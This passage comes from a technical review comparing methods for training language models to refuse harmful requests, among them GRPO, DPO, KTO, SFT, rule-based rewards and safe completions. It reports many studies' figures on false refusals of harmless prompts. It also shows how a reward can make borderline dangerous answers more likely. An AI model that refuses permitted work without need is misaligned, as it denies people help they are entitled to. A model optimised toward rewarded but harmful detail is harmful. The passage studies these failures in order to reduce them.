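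However, these pushes largely cancel when the model keeps writing new responses, unlike the pushes from a few stored refusals. Suppose the model always refuses, using each of two wordings half the time. A group with five of the first and three of the second makes the first wording slightly more likely, and the next group may do the reverse. The pushes have a net effect only if the model sometimes gives a response with a different score, and then the groups with mixed scores already provide nearly all the information. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average GRPO update with eight responses is 7/8 of the update with a fixed baseline. A shared baseline therefore can't give the model an example of a refusal that it never writes.

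Other remedies give each token its own signal. Yu and colleagues describe RL-ZVP as building advantages from the model's uncertainty at each token, so training can continue when all scores are equal. Their own method, EP-GRPO, measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model at each token and uses the raw score to set the direction of the update. The motivation is a result from mathematics, where randomly replacing the most uncertain 5% of tokens hurt accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing the least uncertain 5%.

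Uncertainty may be a poor guide to what matters in a refusal. If a model starts with "I'm" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time, the entropy of that choice is 0.06. A later choice among four equally likely phrases has an entropy of 1.39, about 25 times higher, although it affects only the wording. A training signal proportional to entropy would therefore mostly train the phrasing.

### What worked in safety training

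Chen and colleagues tested three general remedies for vanishing advantages against plain GRPO on Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. The safety error is the average of the harmful response rates on three tests and the false refusal rate on XSTest.

| Training | Safety error | Harmful responses on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 35.1% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 27.7% |
| GDPO | 16.1% | 28.7% |
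| NGRPO | 16.1% | 27.1% |
| MDP-GRPO | 16.5% | 28.6% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 12.5% | 23.2% |
| Beacon | 1.9% | 4.0% |

None of the three remedies improved the average over plain GRPO. Beacon, the paper's own method, adds an SFT term on a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt, so the model has a target even when all eight sampled answers are harmful. It also trains only on the responses with the largest differences in advantage. On harmless prompts, it scores usefulness as well as safety and keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

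The reference answers came from ThinkSafe, an existing SFT method, which gives a useful comparison. The table shows the safety error for four models.

| Model | Before | GRPO | SFT (ThinkSafe) | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 24.9% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% | 15.5% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 6.3% |

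On the Qwen models, SFT on safe answers achieved most of Beacon's improvement without reinforcement learning. On the DeepSeek models, GRPO did somewhat better than SFT, but it raised false refusals from 0.4% to 25.6% on the larger one. Beacon did better than SFT and GRPO on all four models.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the reference answers. Removing them from Beacon raised the error on Qwen3-8B only from 1.9% to 4.7%, still far below GRPO's 15.5%. Some of the figures in this comparison are also inconsistent. One version has a reported average error of 2.4%, but its false refusal rate of 14.4% alone would contribute 3.6 points to an average of four tests. The results still suggest that giving the model a safe answer to learn from works better than adjusting the advantages. For prompts that draw only harmful answers, a developer can start with SFT and use GRPO once some of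 the responses are refusals.

### Giving refusals different scores

When all the responses are refusals, the developer can restore a contrast by scoring the quality of each one. Suppose a bare refusal scores 0.6, a refusal that explains the problem scores 0.8, and a refusal that also offers safe help scores 1.0. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.163, so the bare refusal has an advantage of (0.6 − 0.8)/0.163 = −1.22.

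| Scores in the group | Bare refusal | Explained refusal | Refusal with safe help | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | −1.22 | 0 | +1.22 | – |
| 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 | −1.22 | 0 | +1.22 | – |
| 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and a harmful answer at 0 | 0 | +0.53 | +1.07 | −1.60 |

The first two rows have the same advantages because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A judge's random preference between two refusals therefore has as much effect as a real difference in quality. Rounding the scores to a few levels would turn most near-ties into exact ties. Subtracting the mean without dividing would keep small differences small, at 0.01 instead of 0.2 in this example.

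The bare refusal gets a negative advantage even though it is safe. This resembles the case where refusals fell after DPO trained a model to prefer one refusal over another. GRPO partly protects against this because it keeps sampling from the current model. If harmful answers become more common, they appear in later groups and score 0. But most groups won't include a rare harmful answer, so a developer should also measure the refusal rate during training.

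Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, used scores of this kind to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A response that complied with a harmful request scored 0, and a refusal scored

0.55 + 0.45 · Q

where Q, from 0 to 1, is a judge model's rating of the refusal. It gives 70% of the weight to how well the model refuses and 30% to how well it directs the user to something safe and informative. Even the worst refusal thus scores well above any harmful answer. About 800 of the prompts were plain harmful requests that the model already refused, and 800 were reworded requests that it answered.

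Markasserithodi and colleagues report that both the plain and the reworded requests gave almost no training signal. This is expected for the reworded requests, where most answers scored 0. It is surprising for the plain ones, unless the judge gave the refusals almost the same score, because GRPO magnifies even small differences. GRPO still raised refusals of the reworded requests from 0% to 48%. The researchers then sampled more responses, picked the best refusal for each reworded request, and used SFT to train the model on these refusals, other refusals, and ordinary helpful answers. Where the model never refused, another model wrote the refusal.

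After both stages, the model scored 43% lower on average across five kinds of attack, on a measure that combines compliance with how specific and convincing the answer is. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests. But its score on MT-Bench, a test of general chat quality, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, and it refused more harmless requests that involved fiction or role play. The reported results don't separate the effect of grading the refusals from that of simply rewarding them.

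### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI had already scored the quality of refusals in 2024, using PPO. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, break a policy on refusals into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response judges the user". A grader model estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

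R = score from the ordinary reward model + Σ wᵢφᵢ

To set the weights wᵢ, the researchers generated four responses to each prompt. For a request the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer containing the forbidden content. The researchers chose weights to make each better response score at least 1 point more than each worse one. If an ideal refusal scores 3 and a judgmental one scores 2.5, the loss for that pair is 0.5.

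The method therefore needs some harmful answers. But it has so few weights that about 300 prompts per category were enough to fit them, so a developer might be able to use only mild topics. The method also needs a capable grader, since the largest grader averaged 94% accuracy on the individual statements and the smallest averaged 44%.

Human evaluators compared three models. The F1 score combines the two other measures and is high only if both are high.

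| Training data or reward | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-based rewards produced a higher F1 score than human labels because the model refused far fewer harmless requests, but the model trained on human labels was safer. F1 gives equal weight to refusing a harmless request and complying with a harmful one, which isn't appropriate for a request about a nerve agent.

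An earlier model trained on the human labels refused every harmless request in the test set. Mu and colleagues traced this to the data, which lacked low-ranked refusals of harmless prompts. In DPO and KTO, needless refusals can fill the same gap as negative examples.

Their ideal refusal of most forbidden requests was a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, and extra text lowered the score. The bare refusal in the worked example would score highest under that policy, but a year later OpenAI's training rewarded nearly the opposite kind of refusal.

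### Safe-completion training

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the training that OpenAI used for GPT-5, which is based on whether the response is safe instead of whether the user seems to have bad intentions. In the paper's example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the wording was neutral but refused when it sounded more suspicious, although the user wanted the same information both times.

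The first stage is SFT on three kinds of response: a direct answer to a harmless request, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives reasons and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A response that fully follows the policy has an s of 1, a severe violation has 0, and a minor one falls in between. A response can be helpful either by doing what the user asked or by offering safe alternatives and a well-reasoned refusal. The scores below are invented to show the effect.

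| Response to a dangerous request | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Answer with a borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Full harmful answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With GRPO, this reward would provide a contrast on a prompt that draws only refusals, as long as some refusals are more helpful than others. If all eight responses were severe violations, they would still all score 0.

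Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made responses safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal gets the lowest rating, so some of that gain comes from the change in refusal style.

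On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the two models were equally safe and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. GPT-5 beat o3 by larger margins, including 10 percentage points in safety on malicious requests, but those two models differ in much more than their safety training.

People also compared the two matched models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

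### Whether people value the differences

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate 3,840 responses. Each participant read a question and an assigned motive, either innocent or malicious, and then saw a response. People reacted worst to bare refusals. The least disliked alternative to a full answer was a general reply that left out anything usable and didn't openly refuse. It lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a bare refusal did. Explained refusals and refusals that offered related information fell in between, with explained refusals rated slightly higher.

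The evidence therefore gives some support to the worked example's gap between a bare refusal and the other responses, but not to its ranking of the top two. A coarser scale that gives both 1.0 would fit the evidence better. The questions were also mild and ambiguous, such as a request for classic jokes, and the participants were all from the United States and playing a role. They preferred full answers even when their assigned motive was malicious, so user ratings can't measure safety.

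Standard reward models don't match these preferences. Zheng and colleagues tested six, including GPT-4o as a judge, and found that they often ranked the general reply last. When the motive was malicious, several ranked the bare refusal first. A developer who used such a model to score refusals in GRPO could train the policy towards the style that people like least.

Judges are also less reliable on style than on whether a model refused. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge model agreed with human labels for 95% of responses on the type of action, from full compliance to refusal, but agreement was 83% on whether a refusal provided a safe alternative. Scores for refusal quality depend on the second kind of judgement, and GRPO magnifies errors in those judgements.

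A model can also get a higher quality score without becoming more useful. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wrote supportive refusals for topics such as self-harm and violence, with a coping step and a referral to outside help. Instructing a model to respond this way raised its quality score by 28%, according to a judge model that the researchers had checked against two human raters. But the score partly measured whether the response contained the requested elements, and nobody tested the refusals on people in distress. After SFT on 14 fixed responses reused across thousands of prompts, the model refused and gave referrals almost every time, but its responses became less relevant.

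Kim and Kim found that training on the reasons for a refusal reduced false refusals, so explanations may have a benefit that user ratings don't capture.

### When a helpfulness score rewards harm

In the safe-completion example, the answer with a borderline detail scores 0.54 and the bare refusal only 0.10. In a GRPO group with one borderline answer and seven bare refusals, the borderline answer would get an advantage of +2.65. Replacing one bare refusal with a helpful refusal that scores 0.70 lowers this to +1.36, so training still makes the borderline answer more likely. Its advantage turns negative only when helpful refusals are common enough to bring the mean above 0.54. The SFT stage probably helps here, because it teaches the model to give helpful refusals before the scoring begins.

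Judging errors make this worse. If the safety judge doesn't detect the dangerous detail and gives s = 1, the answer scores 0.9, which is higher than the best refusal. Reinforcement learning would then make this kind of answer more common.

In their controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that safe-completion models gave unsafe responses slightly more often to malicious requests about illicit acts. They argue that the additional failures are probably less severe, because a smaller share of these models' unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful. But that share could also fall if the models gave just as many severely harmful responses and many more mild ones. The human ratings are better evidence because they cover all responses. The proportion rated clearly unsafe, the lowest of four levels, fell by a third. However, the reviewers were not required to have expertise in weapons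 and might miss a dangerous technical detail.

For the most serious topics, a developer could set the reward to 0 for any response that doesn't fully follow the policy, and score helpfulness only among those that do. The borderline answer would then score 0 and the bare refusal 0.10. *CHASE* uses a similar rule, ranking every refusal above every harmful answer. This reward would no longer distinguish mild from severe violations, so more groups of harmful answers would tie at 0. That loss is small, because giving the mildest of eight harmful answers a higher score would still train the model to produce it.

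Beacon avoids the conflict by scoring only safety on dangerous prompts. On harmless prompts, the reward is the smaller of the safety score and the average of safety, usefulness and honesty. A needless refusal that scores 1, 0.1 and 0.7 on these three measures gets 0.6, while a good answer that scores 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 gets about 0.92. This rewards helpfulness on harmless prompts without rewarding risky detail on dangerous ones. However, equally safe refusals of a dangerous prompt again get the same score, so GRPO does not favor the more helpful one.

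## Comparing methods and testing the trained model

No test seems to have compared SFT, KTO, a pointwise loss, and DPO on generated pairs using the same model and the same all-refusal prompts, though a developer choosing between them would want one. Published comparisons usually give every method a complete pair for every prompt, or change the data along with the method. They are still useful because they show how a training run can look successful without making the model safer.

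### Eleven losses on the same pairs

Alami and colleagues made the widest comparison, training Falcon 11B, an open model from 2024, with eleven losses on the same 47,077 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, then labelled the answers to about 14,000 plain harmful prompts and 31,000 adversarial ones. The best losses raised the share of safe answers across both sets from 57.64% to 99.90%. The table shows five of the eleven losses, with scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

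| Loss | Safe answers, plain prompts | Attack success | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 45.6% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| ORPO | 66.4% | 33.1% | – | – |
| NCA | 98.0% | 3.5% | 37.1% | 1.5% |
| KTO | 98.7% | 1.1% | 36.3% | 0.1% |
| DPO | 99.3% | 1.0% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| IPO | 99.9% | 0.1% | 27.4% | 0.5% |

Alami and colleagues prefer NCA because it made the model much safer without the losses in mathematics they saw with the other methods. Those losses are weak evidence, since Falcon could solve only 1.2% of the problems to begin with. IPO's drop of 11 points in instruction following is a clearer loss. The study also did not test for false refusals, and a model that refused everything would have scored close to 100% for safety.

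Every prompt in this data had a better and a worse response, and KTO trained on both. The results therefore compare losses on complete pairs, where most of them worked, and do not show how any of them would perform when trained on refusals alone.

### A perfect margin and unchanged answers

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* tried DPO three times on a small Portuguese-language model before abandoning the method. The most informative attempt paired good refusals with the model's own harmful answers. By the end of training, the model ranked nearly every pair correctly, and the margin (the gap in implicit reward between the two responses) had reached 1.03. Yet the model refused none of four training prompts and none of 16 new ones.

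The training figures help explain how this can happen. The implicit reward of the preferred refusals had risen to 0.85, which with β at 0.1 means their log probability had risen by 8.5. That of the harmful answers had fallen by about 1.8. If a refusal has 20 tokens and the gain is spread evenly, each token becomes about 53% more likely, so an opening word with a probability of 1% rises to only 1.5%. The model still almost always opens with something else, and the rest of the refusal doesn't follow. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* gives much the same explanation, that the margin compares two given texts while the model's behaviour depends on which token it picks first.

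Pairs from other sources didn't help either, including about 28,400 third-party pairs in the latest attempt. SFT did help. After the developers trained the model on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers and 1,700 general examples, it refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful prompts, up from 1–3%, but also 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. This doesn't prove that SFT is better than DPO, because the two methods used different data and most of the DPO attempts used an earlier version of the model.

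A separate set of runs varied only the share of general data in the SFT mix. As that share rose from 10% to 50%, false refusals fell from 11 to 2 of 34 harmless prompts. Refusals of harmful prompts fell from 16 to 14 of 16, a difference too small to mean much.

### Fewer false refusals in Hausa, but worse answers

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) tested DPO after SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in Hausa, a West African language. They machine-translated 10,000 examples of prompts and responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, and people corrected 3,000 of the translations. Quality is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of the language in replies to harmful prompts.

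| Training | False refusals | Helpfulness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 25.6% | 0.02 |
| SFT on the 3,000 corrected examples | 40.5% | 18.0% | 0.24 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 25.5% | 0.02 |
| SFT on all 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 26.0% | 0.35 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 23.5% | 0.04 |

False refusals fell from 40.5% to 11.0% after DPO, but all three measures only returned to about where they had been before SFT. When asked in Hausa about a local food, the untuned model and both DPO models switched to Chinese, while both SFT models at least replied in Hausa. Lemofouet and colleagues think DPO made the models less fluent because its loss rewards only the difference between two responses. An error that left out the SFT weights would produce the same pattern, and the published results don't rule it out.

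All five versions scored 100% for refusing harmful prompts, but the judge counted any harmless text as a refusal. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the untuned model described the shop. A model can therefore get a perfect score just because it can't write usable Hausa.

According to Lemofouet and colleagues, the 7,000 uncorrected examples each paired two safe responses of different quality, so they offered no contrast between safe and unsafe. Adding these examples helped SFT a good deal but changed almost nothing for DPO. The results showed no collapse like the one Razin and colleagues saw with pairs of refusals, but a safety test on which every model scores 100% would probably have missed one.

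### Opposite effects on Arabic models

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) compared five models on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts. They first tried SFT on refusals alone, as a cautionary example. Three models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps (about 320 examples), and the other two did so within 30 steps.

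The researchers then mixed in helpful answers and chose the best SFT version of each model for DPO. In half of the 20,000 preference pairs, a refusal was preferred to a harmful answer, and in the other half, a helpful answer was preferred to a needless refusal. Each table cell gives the refusal rate on harmless prompts, then on harmful ones. The fifth model, Fanar, has no direct measurement after this training.

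| Model | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 16.5% / 92.3% | 16.3% / 88.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 22.0% / 92.8% | 31.3% / 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.9% / 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 18.6% / 92.4% | 13.7% / 89.5% |

DPO did not improve both refusal rates on any of the four models. After training, Llama refused more prompts, both harmful and harmless. The three Qwen models refused fewer of both, even though the 10,000 training pairs preferred refusing harmful prompts.

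Some of this may be chance, because Zbib and colleagues repeated only the SFT runs with different random seeds. With another version of the preference data, two DPO runs on Llama differed only in the order of the data file, which the software probably reshuffled anyway. One run ended with 29.5% false refusals and the other with 74.8%. A developer should train at least two or three times before trusting the direction of a change.

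### Losing refusals to ordinary preference data

DPO can also weaken refusals when its data have little to do with safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) used the same SFT to teach several copies of a 1-billion-parameter model to refuse, then ran DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For a copy whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from about 89% by 32 percentage points. It fell 12 points on AdvBench, whose requests are plainly harmful, and 52 points on the unsafe prompts of XSTest.

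A copy trained on 500 million tokens of safety-related text at the end of pretraining lost 24 points overall, although it had refused no more than the other copy before DPO. It also refused more harmless prompts, so the extra text preserved a general tendency to refuse. Reinforcement learning caused a similar loss. After GRPO training to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the web-text copy's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 17 points.

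Leaving all-refusal prompts out of preference training doesn't protect the model's refusals of them, because training on other prompts can still weaken those refusals. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) builds pairs only from prompts whose sampled responses differ enough in helpfulness or safety, which excludes prompts that draw only near-identical refusals. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided this weakening when they trained Apertus on pairs that came mostly from harmless prompts, perhaps because the other pairs ranked refusals above harmful answers and the training loss included an SFT term.

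A more thoroughly pretrained model may be less fragile. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a checkpoint trained on about 4 trillion tokens instead of 49 billion. After the same DPO, it still refused about 85% of harmful requests on average, compared with about 57% for the checkpoint trained on less data.

### Why the studies disagree

The refusal rate before DPO explains part of the disagreement. The Portuguese model almost never refused, so DPO had to make rare refusal openings more likely. In the Arabic models, SFT had already made refusals common, and a modest update could switch the model between refusing and answering borderline prompts. But Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 3B had nearly identical refusal rates before DPO, and those rates then moved in opposite directions, so some other difference between the models or runs must also matter.

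Model size poorly explains the difference. The Portuguese model has 1.7 billion parameters and hardly changed, while the 1-billion-parameter copy that was last trained on web text lost more than a third of its refusals. The strength of the update may matter more. The Portuguese run trained an adapter, a small add-on to the model, for 153 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001. Adapters usually need higher learning rates than full training, so this run may have been too weak to change the model much. The Arabic runs used half that rate but updated all the model's parameters.

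The source of the pairs may also explain the different results. Neuwinger and colleagues built pairs from the model's own answers, and DPO reduced false refusals on Llama 3.1 8B. Zbib and colleagues used ready-made pairs, many of them translated, and false refusals on the closely related Llama 3 8B rose by 9 points. Both datasets included pairs in which a helpful answer was preferred to a needless refusal. The rise fits the finding in the *Index SLM Technical Report* that unfamiliar refusals make a model refuse more, but false refusals fell in the Qwen models trained on the same ready-made pairs. The two studies also differ in language, model version and the added SFT term.

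Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. The Hausa test counted nonsense as safe, whereas the Arabic test counted only refusals. When people read 44 Arabic responses that didn't effectively refuse harmful prompts, they found that 25 were harmful. The other 19 were half-hearted refusals, confused replies or safe redirections. A fall of 3 points in the refusal rate may therefore mean a rise of less than 2 points in harmful answers.

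### A test procedure

Detecting all of these failures takes more than one measurement. A developer needs to compare the trained model with the starting model on the probability of the preferred responses, answers to the training prompts, answers to new attacks, false refusals and general ability. The table lists what the main failures look like.

| What the tests find | Probable fault |
|---|---|
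| The margin grows, but the model still answers the training prompts harmfully | The update is too weak to change how answers begin |
| The margin grows, and the model refuses fewer training prompts | Likelihood displacement towards harmful answers |
| The model refuses the training prompts but complies when they are reworded | It has learned the wording of the prompts |
| The model refuses both harmful and harmless prompts more often | The data are one-sided, or training has gone on too long |
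| Harmful answers disappear, but ordinary replies become wrong or incoherent | Training has damaged the model's general ability |

**Probability of preferred responses.** The developer should record the log probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses separately, because the margin alone doesn't reveal likelihood displacement. The probability of the first few tokens is also worth recording, since it would have revealed the problem in the Portuguese run. These figures can serve as warnings, but they can't show that a model is safe. Preferred responses became less likely in some of the runs where Razin and colleagues saw refusals rise.

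**Answers to training prompts.** The next step is to let the model answer some of its training prompts freely, with several samples for each. This takes minutes, and four prompts were enough to expose the failed Portuguese run. The prompt format has to match the one used in training, because the wrong format can make a good model look broken or a harmful one look safe. In tests of *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* with the formats of other chat models, the average probability of the generated tokens fell from 0.66 to 0.35, and a question about photosynthesis produced a description of a photograph.

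**New attacks.** The test should include jailbreak wordings, languages and prefilled openings that weren't used in training. After SFT, Qwen2.5 3B refused 92.8% of harmful prompts in standard Arabic but only 34.8% of a separate set in Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters). The judge was also less accurate on Arabizi, at 77.5% against 88.7% overall, but that can't explain a gap of this size. Test prompts also shouldn't overlap with the training data. Lu and colleagues found that 196 of 1,000 prompts in one of their tests also appeared in the sources of their safety text, and removed them.

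The test needs enough prompts to detect rare failures. If the model gives no harmful answers to 16 harmful prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 17%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With no harmful answers to 300 prompts, the upper limit is 1%. For a weapons question, where one harmful answer could have grave consequences, the developer should also sample answers to the same prompt hundreds of times.

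**False refusals.** This test should include both ordinary questions and harmless prompts that resemble the training prompts. *DOG-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to select preference pairs, uses the 250 safe prompts of XSTest to check that a drop in successful attacks doesn't just reflect more refusals. It counts a partial refusal as half a refusal. When Neuwinger and colleagues counted only full refusals, most of the false refusals that SFT had added disappeared. It is safest to report full and partial refusals separately.

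The developer must also decide beforehand how many false refusals are acceptable. Zbib and colleagues recommend setting a target for the deployment and keeping a training stage only if it brings the model closer to that target. In their runs, raising the required refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 95% increased false refusals by 8 to 23 points, and one model never reached 95%. That increase might be acceptable for a model that answers questions about pathogens, but hardly for a homework helper.

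**General ability.** Tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following should be ones on which the starting model does reasonably well, unlike Falcon on MATH. When Neuwinger and colleagues trained the base version of Apertus on safety data without general instructions, its MMLU score fell from 60.1% to 47.0% after SFT and DPO. With general instructions in the SFT mix, it fell only to 58.9%. Someone should also read a sample of ordinary replies, since a reader of Hausa would have noticed the Chinese answers at once.

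The judge also needs testing. In the final Portuguese test, an automatic rule suggested that the model had not refused six of 218 harmful prompts, but a manual check found only one harmful answer. In another test, the judge model refused to score two of six safety prompts, whatever the response, and the software averaged the other four without warning. Developers should count the judge's refusals and have people read some of the responses it labels safe as well as those it flags.

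### The missing comparison

Chen and colleagues' study of GRPO comes fairly close to the comparison that developers need. They measured safety, false refusals and reasoning for six SFT methods, DPO, GRPO, and SFT followed by GRPO. But they included neither KTO nor a pointwise loss, and they focused mainly on prompts that draw only harmful answers. Neuwinger and colleagues' model gave no harmful answer to many prompts, but they left those prompts out of DPO. Lim and colleagues compared SFT, KTO and DPO in Singlish, but used less data for DPO.

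A direct test would start with one safety-trained model and a large set of harmful prompts on mild topics, such as petty fraud, so that researchers can safely generate and store the missing harmful answers. They would sample 64 responses to each prompt and keep perhaps 2,000 prompts that drew only refusals. If none of the 64 responses is harmful, the prompt's true rate of harmful answers is probably below 5%. The researchers would then use adversarial prompting to get one harmful answer per prompt from the same model, and check each answer by hand.

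Some losses can be used with or without those harmful answers, so researchers can separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

| Loss | Refusals only | Refusals and generated harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Yes | No, because SFT has no use for bad responses |
| KTO | Yes | Yes |
| Pointwise DPO, baseline fixed at 0 | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | No, because there are no pairs | Yes |

That makes six kinds of run. Each should be done with and without the same set of harmless prompts and helpful answers, making twelve runs in total. Another copy of the model should train on the harmless data alone, to show how far refusals fall when the model isn't trained on them. A run on pairs in which both responses are refusals would also be useful, since nobody seems to have repeated that experiment on a newer model.

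An equal data budget is hard to define because a DPO pair contains two responses, so 2,000 pairs hold about twice as much text as 2,000 refusals. The fairest comparison probably uses the same prompts and number of training steps for every method, and reports the amount of text. KTO on both kinds of response would then use the same text as DPO, which gives at least one clean comparison between losses.

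Each method also needs its own learning rate. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) compared SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and found that the balance between safety and refusals after SFT depended more on the learning rate than on extra computation or different examples. Trying three rates for each of the twelve combinations takes 36 runs, and repeating the best run for each combination with two more random seeds adds 24. Zbib and colleagues did 130 runs on models of similar size to those in most of these studies, so a total of 60 is realistic.

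The model refuses nearly 100% of the plain prompts before this training, so any benefit has to appear under attack, on jailbreak versions of held-out prompts and with prefilled openings. The harm would appear as refusals of harmless prompts. The researchers could pick a version of each model that refuses no more than 5% of harmless prompts on a separate validation set, then compare attack success rates. Distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 5% one with reasonable confidence takes about 430 test prompts per model.

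If KTO and SFT on refusals alone gave the same results, as the formulas suggest they would when the refusals are nearly identical, developers could train without the reference model. If adding the harmful answers lowered attack success under KTO, pointwise DPO and DPO alike, the missing response would matter more than the choice of loss. The Arabic results are a good reason to repeat the whole comparison on a second model family before relying on either conclusion.
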